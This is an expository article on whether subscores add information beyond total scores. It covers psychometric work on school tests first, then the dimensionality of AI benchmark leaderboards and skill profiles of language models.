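Most educational subscores come from tests built to measure one overall skill. Schools or other clients ask for more detail, so the testing company sorts the existing questions into categories, a practice psychometricians call retrofitting. In the United States, this demand has come partly from federal law. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 and the Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced it in 2015, both required diagnostic information on individual students who took mandatory tests.

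Retrofitting usually fails because of how developers choose questions. They try out more questions than they need and tend to drop the ones that don't correlate with the rest of the test. This makes the total more reliable, but it also removes questions that could distinguish one skill from another. Edwards thinks the poor record of subscores is probably a direct result of the field's success in building one-dimensional tests.

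Grouping the questions differently doesn't make subscores more informative. Wainer and colleagues examined another test for prospective elementary school teachers, whose questions could be grouped into seven subscores by content, such as science and fine arts, or ten by skill, such as managing a classroom. They concluded that the questions were "fiercely unidimensional" and that any set of subscores would give essentially the same information.

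Expert opinion about which skills a test involves is not enough to justify subscores either. For iSkills, a test of information and communications technology literacy, an expert committee identified seven areas of performance. Factor analysis found one factor, and models based on the seven areas didn't fit the data, so the testing program reports only an overall score. The seven skills may still exist, but the test can't distinguish them if people who have one tend to have the others, or if it has too few questions on each.

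Personality questionnaires show that short subscores can be reliable. The revised NEO Personality Inventory has 30 subscores of only eight items each, with reliabilities from 0.61 to 0.85 and an average of 0.75. Each subscore covers a narrow trait, so its items measure much the same thing. "Mathematics" on a teaching exam includes algebra, geometry, problem solving and reading charts, and covering them all takes many more questions. Narrowing the subject to geometry might make a short subscore more reliable, but geometry would probably overlap heavily with the other parts of mathematics.

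The subscores that passed in Benton's count either had many items or came from tests of relatively distinct abilities. Three of the four subscores in a trial version of the North Carolina Test of Computer Skills had added value. Edwards reports that Haberman, Sinharay, Feinberg and Wainer conclude in their book on subscores that useful subscores are "extraordinarily unlikely" unless developers plan for them from the beginning.

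Some testing programs report average subscores for schools or colleges instead, because they believe errors will cancel out over many students. Sinharay and colleagues call this a common misconception. Averaging reduces the errors in both the subscores and the total, and a college whose students do well in mathematics may also do well in everything else. Some average subscores therefore have no added value.

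### Partial credit and sampling error

The 2010 survey dealt almost entirely with questions marked right or wrong. *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items* (Gorney and Sinharay, 2024) studied questions with more than two possible scores, such as an essay marked from 0 to 5, and found that subscores pass more often on such tests. This is probably because each question provides more information, so a subscore with few questions can still be fairly reliable. Rules of thumb such as "20 items" may therefore be too strict for tests with partial credit, including AI benchmarks that grade answers against a detailed rubric.

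The surveys also classify subscores as passing or failing based on sample estimates, so some borderline subscores could have been classified differently with another sample. The significance tests that Sinharay proposed in 2019 can flag these cases for both plain and augmented subscores.

The short forms show roughly how much sample size matters. The correlations of 0.42 and 0.50 differ by 0.08. If the science subscore and the total on Form B correlate at about 0.84, this difference has a standard error of about 0.006 with 6,000 candidates, so chance can't explain it. With 40 candidates, the standard error would be about 0.08, as large as the difference.

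### Strong and weak labels

Testing programs sometimes replace numerical subscores with categories such as "weak", "average" and "strong". Richard Feinberg and Matthias von Davier proposed one such system and argued that it would help with teaching and remedial work. In *A Note on the Use of Categorical Subscores*, Gorney and Sinharay (2025) tested that claim by checking whether the labels matched those that candidates' true subscores would have earned, and whether candidates got the same labels on parallel forms. The labels were often inaccurate, inconsistent or both, and Gorney and Sinharay see no justification for using them to plan teaching.

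Labels can hide how close a candidate was to the cutoff. On a ten-question subscore, one lucky guess can move someone from "weak" to "average", and a reader who sees only the label can't tell whether that happened. People can also read far more into a low subscore than it supports. *How Are Subscores Reported?*, a chapter of the same book on subscores, describes Daisy, a pupil with excellent grades whose parents took one relatively low mathematics subscore as evidence of a learning disability. They used it to press the school for an individualized education plan with special accommodations.

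### Predicting something outside the test

Haberman's criterion concerns only how well a score predicts the true subscore. Most people who use a test care about something else, such as whether a candidate will teach well or a pupil will pass next year. Whether a subscore passes the criterion doesn't establish whether it helps predict these outcomes.

Few researchers have checked whether subscores are related to anything outside the test, or whether feedback from them improves later performance, and Sinharay and colleagues found little evidence of either. The one exception they name is unpublished work from 1981 on the psychology test of the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. The test's subscores were more closely related to the number of courses students had taken in the relevant subjects than to the number they had taken in other areas.

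Haberman (2008), in *Subscores and Validity*, showed that there is a limit to how much a subscore can help. Suppose an employer already uses the total $x$ to predict job performance $y$, and now adds the subscore $s$. The only new information is the residual $d$, the difference between the subscore and the value expected from the total. The share of the variance in job performance that the employer can explain rises by the squared correlation between $y$ and $d$. Measurement errors on the test are unrelated to job performance, so this correlation splits into two parts:

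$$\Delta R^2=\rho^2(y,d)=\rho^2(y,d_t)\times\rho^2(d_t,d)\le\rho^2(d_t,d)$$

Here $d_t$ is the part of the residual that comes from true scores, and $\rho^2(d_t,d)$ is the residual's reliability. The improvement, called incremental validity, can't exceed that reliability.

In the earlier example with 20 mathematics and 20 coding questions, the residual is half the difference between the two subscores, so its reliability is the 0.38 calculated for that difference. Using the mathematics subscore alongside the total score could therefore explain at most an additional 38% of the variance in any outside measure. The gain would usually be far smaller. For example, if the true difference between mathematics and coding correlated at 0.3 with job performance, the gain would be 0.09 × 0.38, or about 3%. Both subscores narrowly fail Haberman's criterion, so failing it doesn't rule out a small gain in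 predicting something else.

Anyone with data on the outcome can measure the gain directly. Davison, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *Criterion-Related Validity*, recommend criterion-related profile analysis, which checks whether the subscores explain more of the variation in an outcome than the total does. A regression on the subscores can give each its own weight, while a simple total weights them equally. If the best weights are equal, the profile adds nothing to the prediction. Davison and colleagues illustrate the method with SAT data. In their simulations, the results depended on the sample size and on how closely the subscores correlated, so small samples and overlapping skills are problems for this method too.

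The evidence from actual outcomes is mixed. *Dividing Test Scores into Subcomponents* (Robinson, 2025) looked at the ASVAB, the US military's aptitude test, and found that only the overall score predicted later performance well and that the nine subtests did little to tell skills apart.

Biancarosa, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing Subscores That Add Validity*, had more success by basing three subscores on the types of wrong answers pupils chose instead of on content categories. They gave a reading comprehension test to 625 pupils in third to fifth grade, and all three subscores had added value. The subscores also improved predictions of which pupils would fall short of proficiency on a statewide test, in every grade. A fourth subscore, for how quickly pupils reached correct answers, was reliable too, but it improved the predictions only modestly in fourth and fifth grade and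 not at all in third.

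## Twelve columns of a frontier model leaderboard

AI leaderboards usually have a column for each benchmark and an overall index that combines them. Each column works as a subscore and the index as the total. Each benchmark is a complete test, often with a hundred or more questions, so its score should be far more reliable than the score on a ten-question science section. Reliability is therefore less of a worry than the overlap between columns.

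*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested this on a snapshot of Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The snapshot has 548 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering, so the same model can appear several times. Of these, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to include, and the main results come from the 96 with scores on all twelve.

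Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu calls them economic. In GDPval, judges compare models' output on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks. τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking put an AI agent in conversation with a simulated customer and check whether it makes the right changes to a database. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, hard physics problems, long documents and instruction following. A company that wants a model for office work would naturally look at the economic columns, so it matters whether they add any information to the other eight.

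### One factor

The twelve columns have a mean rank correlation of 0.79, and every pair correlates positively. The economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as closely as with each other. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation table is 9.53 out of a possible 12, so a single dimension accounts for 79% of the variation.

Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real data, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding random ones. For 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks, the first eigenvalue had to exceed 1.79 and the second 1.57. The second was 0.91, so Zhu kept one factor.

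Parallel analysis also kept one factor after Zhu removed the effect of release date from every column. By the rule Zhu set before the analysis, the economic benchmarks therefore have no factor of their own.

Zhu then forced a three-factor solution. All four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classified as scientific coding, had a loading of 0.82 on that factor, and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, had 0.69. Both loadings are higher than those of τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, so "economic" is a doubtful name for the factor, even if the factor is real.

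### Predicting one column from the other eleven

In the second test, Zhu removes one column, such as GDPval, and predicts it from the other eleven. Zhu splits the 96 configurations into five groups and uses four to fit a three-factor model of the eleven columns, then a regression that predicts GDPval from the factor scores. Zhu applies both to the held-out fifth group and repeats the process until every configuration has a prediction. For comparison, another regression uses only the plain average of the eleven columns. If the three factors predict GDPval better than the average does, the leaderboard contains useful information that a single index loses.

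All columns have a variance of 1, which puts the errors on a common scale. Across the four economic benchmarks, the average had a mean squared error of about 0.225 and the three factors had 0.188. The gain was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The average explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and the factors explained 81%. Three of the four benchmarks showed a clear gain individually, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The gain was almost the same (0.038) with only one configuration per model, so repeated entries don't explain it.

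The extra factors that parallel analysis rejected can still reduce errors slightly, even if they are small. An average gives all eleven columns equal weight, whereas a regression on several factors can give more weight to the columns that most resemble the missing one, much as Wainer's augmented subscores do. Parallel analysis would accept a second factor only if it accounted for more variation than one and a half columns. Zhu attributes this high threshold partly to the small sample, but adding models would lower it only towards 1, and a second eigenvalue of 0.91 would still fall short.

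The result reversed when Zhu changed the prediction method. The gain of 0.037 comes from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs while keeping the weights small, and another linear method gave 0.036. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, each of which groups models by applying cutoffs to one input at a time. With these methods, the plain average predicted better on all four benchmarks, by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively, several times the linear gain.

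This reversal probably reflects a weakness of trees on small datasets. They predicted less accurately than ridge regression even from the average alone, and much less accurately from three factors. The first factor explained only 11% of the variance in economic scores, so general ability must be spread across the three factor scores, and a method has to add them up to recover it. Linear regression does that directly, while trees have to approximate the sum with many separate cutoffs, and each tree had only about 77 configurations to learn from. Still, Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, and Zhu chose ridge regression as the main one because it had the smallest errors. The positive result therefore depends partly on a defensible choice made after seeing the data.

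### What the two tests can establish

The factor analysis can show that a group of columns shares enough variation to stand out from noise. If no such group appears, smaller differences may still exist.

The prediction test can detect those smaller differences, but it is weak evidence of whether the missing column is distinctive. The average gain was larger for the eight other benchmarks (0.048) than for the economic four. Each economic column was also predicted partly from the other three, and Zhu notes that withholding all four at once would have been a sharper test. Even a column that the others predicted perfectly, and that was therefore redundant, could easily pass this test.

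Haberman's criterion also takes account of the column's own reliability, $\rho$. Errors in a column are unrelated to the other columns. So if the average of the other eleven explains 77% of the variance in the observed scores, its PRMSE for the true scores is $0.77/\rho$. The column is the better guide if

$$\rho>\frac{0.77}{\rho},\quad\text{or}\quad\rho>\sqrt{0.77}\approx0.88$$

The column would need a reliability of about 0.90 against the three factors. The formula for equally long subscores gives nearly the same break-even reliability, 0.89, for twelve columns with an observed correlation of 0.79 between each pair.

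Zhu worked with benchmark totals, but estimating reliability requires answers to individual questions or repeated runs. A rough calculation still suggests that many columns would pass. A model that gets 60% on a 100-question benchmark has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points, or a variance of 24. If scores in the pool have a standard deviation of 20 points, and no other errors matter, reliability is 1 − 24/400 = 0.94. In a pool of close rivals with a standard deviation of 8 points, reliability would be only 0.63, but the column would probably correlate less with the others and so need less reliability to pass.

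The case for separate reporting is therefore stronger for leaderboard columns than for most school subscores, mainly because the columns are based on more test items. Zhu also favours reporting them separately, because nearly every column added useful information beyond the average in the prediction test.

### Old and new models in one pool

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so mixing generations raises every correlation. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at only 0.30 among models from the same year, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The next year's models score 20 points higher on both. In a pool with equal numbers from each year, the gap between generations adds 100 to both variances and to the covariance, and the correlation becomes

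$$\frac{0.30\times25+100}{25+100}=0.86$$

Anyone who saw only the pooled figure would probably conclude that one of the benchmarks was unnecessary, even though the benchmarks are no more alike than before.

On Zhu's leaderboard, release date explains about half of the variation in models' scores on the leading factor. To see how much of that factor is a time trend, Zhu predicted each column from release date, subtracted the predictions from the actual scores, and repeated the factor analysis on the differences. In the three-factor solution, the first factor's share of the common variance (the variance that columns share) fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so a drop of zero can't be ruled out. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

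This adjustment removes real progress along with anything else that changes over time. That suits someone choosing between current models, who already knows they are better than last year's, but it would make no sense for someone asking how far AI has advanced.

Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language puzzles. The mean rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each subtask score from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) and correlated the prediction errors. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. Size therefore explains part of the overlap, but a model that does better than others of its size on one subtask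 still tends to do better on many of the rest.

Kearns also found a dominant factor, with 72% of the common variance. In a new model that includes size, the largest factor had only 41%, which Kearns attributes to separating size from ability. But the new model also rescales the scores, because they rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. A version with the rescaling but without size produced almost the same split, 41% for the largest factor and 37% for the next, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Zhu had at first read the fall as the effect of size and used it to set a minimum drop of 15 points for the date adjustment, so missing that minimum by a tenth of a point means very little.

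The same problem affects Epoch AI's median correlations, which are 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's page reverses these figures, apparently by mistake.) The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and some pairs of benchmarks share only five models. One benchmark has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), while another covers only models released since December 2024. Benchmarks with long histories will tend to correlate strongly with each other, so the gap of 0.11 between the medians could partly reflect which benchmarks have been around longest. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether the categories measure separate skills.

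### Keeping only the best models

Another way to reduce the effect of progress is to drop the weaker models. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, did this for three sets of benchmarks and measured their effective dimensionality:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of benchmarks and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation table. The result is 1 if all benchmarks rise and fall in perfect step and $k$ if they are uncorrelated. Wang ranked the models by mean score and kept the top half:

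| Set of benchmarks | Number of benchmarks | Dimensions, all models | Dimensions, top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| The same with six older benchmarks | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |

For comparison, the eigenvalues of Zhu's twelve columns imply an effective dimensionality of about 1.6.

Wang concludes that the best models differ in more ways than the full pool suggests. That is probably right, but this measure rises with noise as well as with distinct skills. If twelve benchmarks all measure the same ability, the formula gives 1.2 dimensions when each has a reliability of 0.90 and 3.2 when each has a reliability of 0.50. Dropping the weaker models lowers reliability, so some of the increase in the last column would have appeared even if the benchmarks measured only one ability. LiveBench's top half also has only 19 models.

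Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, divided models by release date instead and measured how much of the variance in four benchmarks a single dimension explained. The share was 92% for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from the following six months, and 64% for four later models. Krakauer suggests that general ability began to splinter when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturated by then, which leaves few real differences between models to correlate.

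### The second dimension

A dominant general factor has at least two possible explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with almost every task, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

That analysis covered the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, 39 at the time, and found one large dimension accounting for about half of the variance. A second dimension was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for office tasks, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weights for video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI. Epoch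 AI takes this as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on agents and coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The analysis also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which leaves some doubt about such a small pattern.

Does this dimension hold up in newer data? The closest test is Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, which covers 34 models released up to March 2026 but only two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for coding and GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science. Scores on the two correlate at 0.72. Amin predicts each model's science score from its coding score:

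$$\text{GPQA}=0.513\times\text{SWE-bench}+46.4$$

A model whose science score falls below this line is better at coding than at science, relative to the other models. Anthropic's models averaged 6.9 points below the line, and Google's averaged 5.5 points above it.

Individual releases varied much more than this suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, but Claude Opus 4.6 was about 3.5 points above it and the later Opus 4.7 was 2.9 points above it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points towards science just by using more computing power per answer. The developer is therefore a poor guide to which way a particular model leans.

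Amin's contrast between coding and science only partly matches Epoch AI's second dimension, which set agentic work against vision and mathematics. Zhu's forced three-factor solution matches it more closely in one respect, because it put most of the agentic benchmarks on one factor and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, on another. Claude's recurring strength in software, which Epoch AI found separately, also fits. The newer data give some support to a difference between agentic work and hard technical reasoning, and less to "Claudiness" as a stable trait. Repeating the original analysis would be a better test, and there are now more data for it, since the index has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

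### Why some studies find one factor and others eight

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a single general factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors across 44 tasks and 60 models, including "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". Kearns's 19 subtasks had five factors by parallel analysis, and six after the adjustment for size.

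Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and also required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. With 60 models and 44 tasks, even random scores would have a largest eigenvalue of about 3.4, so a cutoff of 1 can keep factors that are only noise. Different rules can also give different answers on the same dataset. On Zhu's leaderboard, parallel analysis kept one factor, while a criterion based on statistical fit selected four.

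The choice of tasks also matters, because factor analysis can detect a factor only if it appears in several columns. If a leaderboard has only one physics benchmark, the analysis can't separate skill at physics from the peculiarities of that benchmark. A set of 44 tasks is more likely to include several that need the same narrow skill.

Studies of individual questions avoid this limit because each benchmark contributes many items. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), for example, analysed 858 questions from six benchmarks and found factors that largely matched the benchmarks the questions came from. School mathematics problems from GSM8K dominated one factor, everyday situations from HellaSwag another, and common misconceptions from TruthfulQA a third.

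Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) compared six possible structures for the answers that more than 4,000 open models gave to questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a bifactor structure, with one general factor and a specific factor for each benchmark. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor, but size had little consistent effect on most of the specific ones. Instruction-following, for instance, depended mainly on how developers had tuned a model after its initial training.

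Hardy and colleagues checked whether the benchmark labels mattered by shuffling the questions between benchmarks at random and fitting the models again. The more flexible models still fitted well, so the labels explain only part of the structure that remains after the general factor. Some questions from different benchmarks also had more in common than any of the six structures could explain.

Ranking the models by the general factor also changed their order. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. So even when the general factor is strong, the order at the top, where most buyers look, can be very unreliable.

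The studies by Kearns and by Hardy and colleagues, and part of Wang's, used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped accepting models in March 2025. Many of its entries are variants of the same few open models, so its thousands of rows provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. It is uncertain whether current frontier models have the same question-level structure.

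A factor that follows one benchmark may reflect how the benchmark is built rather than a skill. Questions from the same benchmark usually share a format, a style of wording and a scoring method, and models may differ in how well they handle those. Separating the skill from these effects takes several benchmarks that test the same skill in different ways.

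## A 35-skill mathematics profile of 41 models

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the mathematics questions from MMLU (748) and MMLU-Pro (1,351), both multiple-choice, and the 500 free-response problems of MATH500. They labelled all 2,599 questions using one list of 35 skills and estimated every model's ability on each skill. A developer could use such a profile to decide, for instance, that a model needs more training in geometry.

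### How the profile works

Of the 35 skills, 22 are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials and probability. The other 13 are ways of thinking, such as diagnosing errors and generalising from examples. A language model proposed skills for each question and arranged them in a hierarchy, which experts reviewed in full. The language model then filled in the Q-matrix, the table of which skills each question requires, and experts checked a random 10% of the labels. Questions have an average of 2.5 to 2.9 labels, depending on the benchmark.

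A multidimensional IRT model turns the answers into a profile. Each AI model gets an ability $a_k$ between 0 and 1 for every skill $k$. Each question gets a difficulty $d_k$ for every skill and one discrimination $c$, which sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. For each skill the method computes

$$x_k=q_k\,(a_k-d_k)\,c$$

where $q_k$ is 1 if the question requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. A small neural network converts the 35 values into the probability of a correct answer. Its weights can't be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the prediction.

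The labels have some odd gaps. "Procedure execution", carrying out algorithms or computations accurately, has no questions, although most mathematics problems surely require it. "Procedure construction" has none either, and four more skills have between two and five questions across all three benchmarks. "Synthesis and evaluation" covers 59% to 66% of each benchmark, so accuracy on that skill is nearly the same measure as the total score.

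### Checking abilities against the answers that produced them

Zhang and colleagues first compared each estimated ability with the models' accuracy on the questions labelled with that skill. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in at least two of the three benchmarks for 18 of the 35 skills, and in all three for nine of those. Skills with weak correlations tended to have fewer than ten questions. On MATH500, 15 skills have fewer than ten questions, including eight that have none.

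This evidence is partly circular, because the abilities are estimated from the same answers as the accuracies. A lucky guess on a geometry question raises both. A ten-question score with a reliability of 0.50 correlates at only 0.50 with the score on ten new questions, even though it correlates perfectly with itself. The neural network is also very flexible, since the layer sizes that Zhang and colleagues give imply roughly 400,000 weights, while MATH500 supplies only 20,500 answers.

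Given its advantages, the method should have produced higher correlations. Nineteen skills have more than ten questions in every benchmark, yet only nine skills exceeded 0.7 in all three. One possible reason is that most questions have several labels. If a model fails a question that requires algebra, probability and error diagnosis, the failure doesn't show which ability estimate to lower.

### Agreement between benchmarks

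The next check avoids the circularity by estimating the abilities separately from each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models good at a skill on one benchmark were also good at it on another, using the 19 skills with enough questions. The median correlation was 0.66, and for 14 of the skills the correlation was above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks.

General ability alone could produce this agreement. The 41 models range from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-5.1, which will beat the small model at both geometry and algebra on any benchmark. The skill scores would agree from one benchmark to the next even if the 19 skills were all a single skill.

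The informative comparison is between matching and non-matching skills. Geometry on MATH500 should correlate more closely with geometry on MMLU-Pro than with algebra on MMLU-Pro. If both correlations were about 0.66, the skill labels would be doing no work. Zhang and colleagues report only the matching ones. (An appendix describes a different calculation, which correlates each model's whole profile between benchmarks. That would remove general ability, but profiles could still agree because some skills are hard for every model.)

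The figure of 0.66 is also lower than expected for such a varied pool. Suppose the models' true accuracies on a skill have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each benchmark has 30 questions on it. Plain accuracy would then have a reliability of about 0.85, and two benchmarks that measured only general ability would correlate at about 0.85. So the estimated abilities are probably noisier than plain accuracy would be, or the benchmarks differ in ways the skill names don't show.

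Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, studied 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in eight subject domains. They estimated abilities separately in the four largest domains, and these correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. In data simulated from a single ability, the lowest of the four correlations averaged 0.82, close to the observed 0.81. But with so few models, the lowest correlation would usually have been similar even if the domains had been moderately distinct, so these results are not strong evidence that the domains overlap.

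Their other results were mixed. Questions from the same domain didn't cluster together more than the simulations predicted. But the models' accuracies in different domains had a median correlation of only 0.43, compared with 0.68 in the simulations, and fewer than 1% of simulated datasets had a value that low. Some models therefore seem to be better in some domains than in others. The correlations of 0.43 and 0.81 would be hard to interpret without simulated figures for comparison, as would the 0.66 for mathematics skills.

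### Predicting answers to new questions

Zhang and colleagues also predicted whether models would correctly answer questions left out when estimating their abilities. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a question the model got right has a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Predictions from the 35-skill profile scored 0.80 to 0.89 on new questions from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 on questions from a different benchmark.

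Zhang and colleagues compared this with a one-dimensional IRT model, which could only score exactly 0.500. The difficulty of a new question isn't known in advance, so they gave all new questions the same default difficulty. A model with a single ability then predicts the same chance of success on each new question and cannot rank them. The 35-skill version can rank them because it also receives their skill labels.

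Those labels may simply mark which questions are hard for everyone. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026), the subject of an MMLU question alone predicted 13.5% of the variance in its difficulty. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), subject and difficulty level together account for about 40% of the variance in one small model's success across MATH500 problems. Skill labels probably capture some of the same differences. A method could therefore predict well even if every model's profile had the same shape and differed only in overall level.

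A fair comparison would give the labels to the one-dimensional model too:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_m-\sum_k q_k\,\delta_k$$

Here $P$ is the probability that model $m$ answers correctly, $\theta_m$ is its single ability, and $\delta_k$ is how much harder skill $k$ makes a question for every model. This version can order new questions, so its AUC could be well above 0.5. Giving each model its own $\delta_k$ turns this version into a skill profile. Only the improvement from this change is evidence that models have different strengths and weaknesses. *SkillEval* (2026) comes closer to testing for such differences by controlling for overall accuracy and shuffling the skill labels.

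Paquin and Jain made a fairer comparison on MMLU, with 1,000 open models and just two skills. One version of their IRT model had a single ability, and the other had separate abilities for science and mathematics (STEM) subjects and for everything else. Both versions included a difficulty for every question. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, and the two-ability version predicted held-out answers better. Across roughly 700,000 of these answers, the gain was real but tiny, raising the typical probability assigned to the correct prediction by about 0.035%.

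Still, on a very long test, a subscore can pass Haberman's criterion with a difference this small. At a correlation of 0.965, the MMLU total would have a PRMSE of about 0.96 for STEM ability. The STEM subscore has 3,153 questions, so its reliability in a pool this varied should be above 0.99. On MATH500, by contrast, only four of the 35 mathematics skills have at least 100 questions.

### How many questions a skill needs

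If a model answers $n$ independent questions and gets a share $p$ of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 14 points with 10 questions and 5 points with 100. Halving it takes four times as many questions.

Reliability also depends on the pool of models. The table compares two pools in which all models score around 70%. In the varied pool, true accuracies have a standard deviation of 14.5 points, so a ten-question score has a reliability of 0.50, about the same as on the ten-question exam forms. In the pool of close rivals, the standard deviation is 5 points.

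| Questions | Standard error (points) | Reliability, varied pool | Reliability, close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

A ten-question score can therefore rank models of widely varying ability fairly well and still leave a buyer unsure whether a particular model's true accuracy is 60% or 80%. *Signal and Noise* (Smith, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for models in training. It defines signal as a benchmark's ability to separate better models from worse ones, and noise as the random variation in scores between training steps. Dropping noisy subtasks made the overall results more reliable.

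Scores based on only a few questions also need a different kind of error bar. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so its width is zero for a model that gets 10 out of 10. *Position* recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100% for 10 out of 10, and from 40% to 89% for 7 out of 10. When *Position* appeared, some categories of FrontierMath had fewer than three problems, which is too few for a reliable score whichever interval is used.

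To have added value, a skill score also needs a reliability about as high as its disattenuated correlation with the other skills. In the varied pool, a skill would need about 40 questions if that correlation were 0.80, 90 if it were 0.90, and 190 if it were 0.95. These figures are approximate for the mathematics profile because its skills share questions. On MATH500, 13 of the 35 skills have at least 40 questions, and only "synthesis and evaluation" has 190.

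The calculation assumes that questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to produce many versions of each school problem, changing details such as the names and numbers. Across different selections of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten versions each. A model that can solve one version can usually solve the others, so the extra versions add little information.

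Under a formula used in survey research, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.74 = 7.7, where 10 is the number of versions of each template and 0.74 is the correlation between them. The 100 problems therefore give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Coding tasks overlap less. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from all twelve.

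### Finding weak categories with a shorter test

Developers who test a model repeatedly during training often use only a small part of each benchmark. In *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether these reduced tests still find a model's weakest categories. They used an automatic tagger to sort the questions from eight multilingual benchmarks into as many as 35 categories. For each model, they found the three categories with the lowest accuracy on the full benchmark and counted how many of the three also came out lowest on the reduced test.

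Some of the methods pick questions at random, either from the whole benchmark or within each category. Others use answers from about 29 previously tested models. Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks choose questions that represent many others, and use the earlier models' answers to predict how the new model would do on the rest. DiagAnchor, which Liu and colleagues developed, does this too, but includes questions from every category when it can select enough to cover them all.

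| Method | Weakest three found, 1% of questions | 5% | 10% | Correlation with full model ranking, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 36% | 41% | 0.94 |
| Random within categories | 30% | 46% | 57% | 0.93 |
| Anchor Points | 61% | 62% | 63% | 0.93 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 58% | 62% | 63% | 0.96 |
| DiagAnchor | 60% | 66% | 72% | 0.94 |

A random tenth of the questions ranks the models almost as well as the full benchmark does, but identifies fewer than half of their weakest categories. Picking three categories at random would identify about 10%. Weak categories are harder to identify because each category has only a share of the sampled questions, while the ranking can use all of them. Even the best method misses more than a quarter of the weakest categories when it uses a tenth of the questions.

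The results at 1% look too good. On SAGE, a benchmark with 571 questions in 16 categories, a 1% test has six questions, yet DiagAnchor still found 66% of the models' three weakest categories. Six answers can't show which three of 16 categories are weakest, so nearly all of this information must come from the earlier models. Anchor Points likewise gained only two or three percentage points from ten times as many questions.

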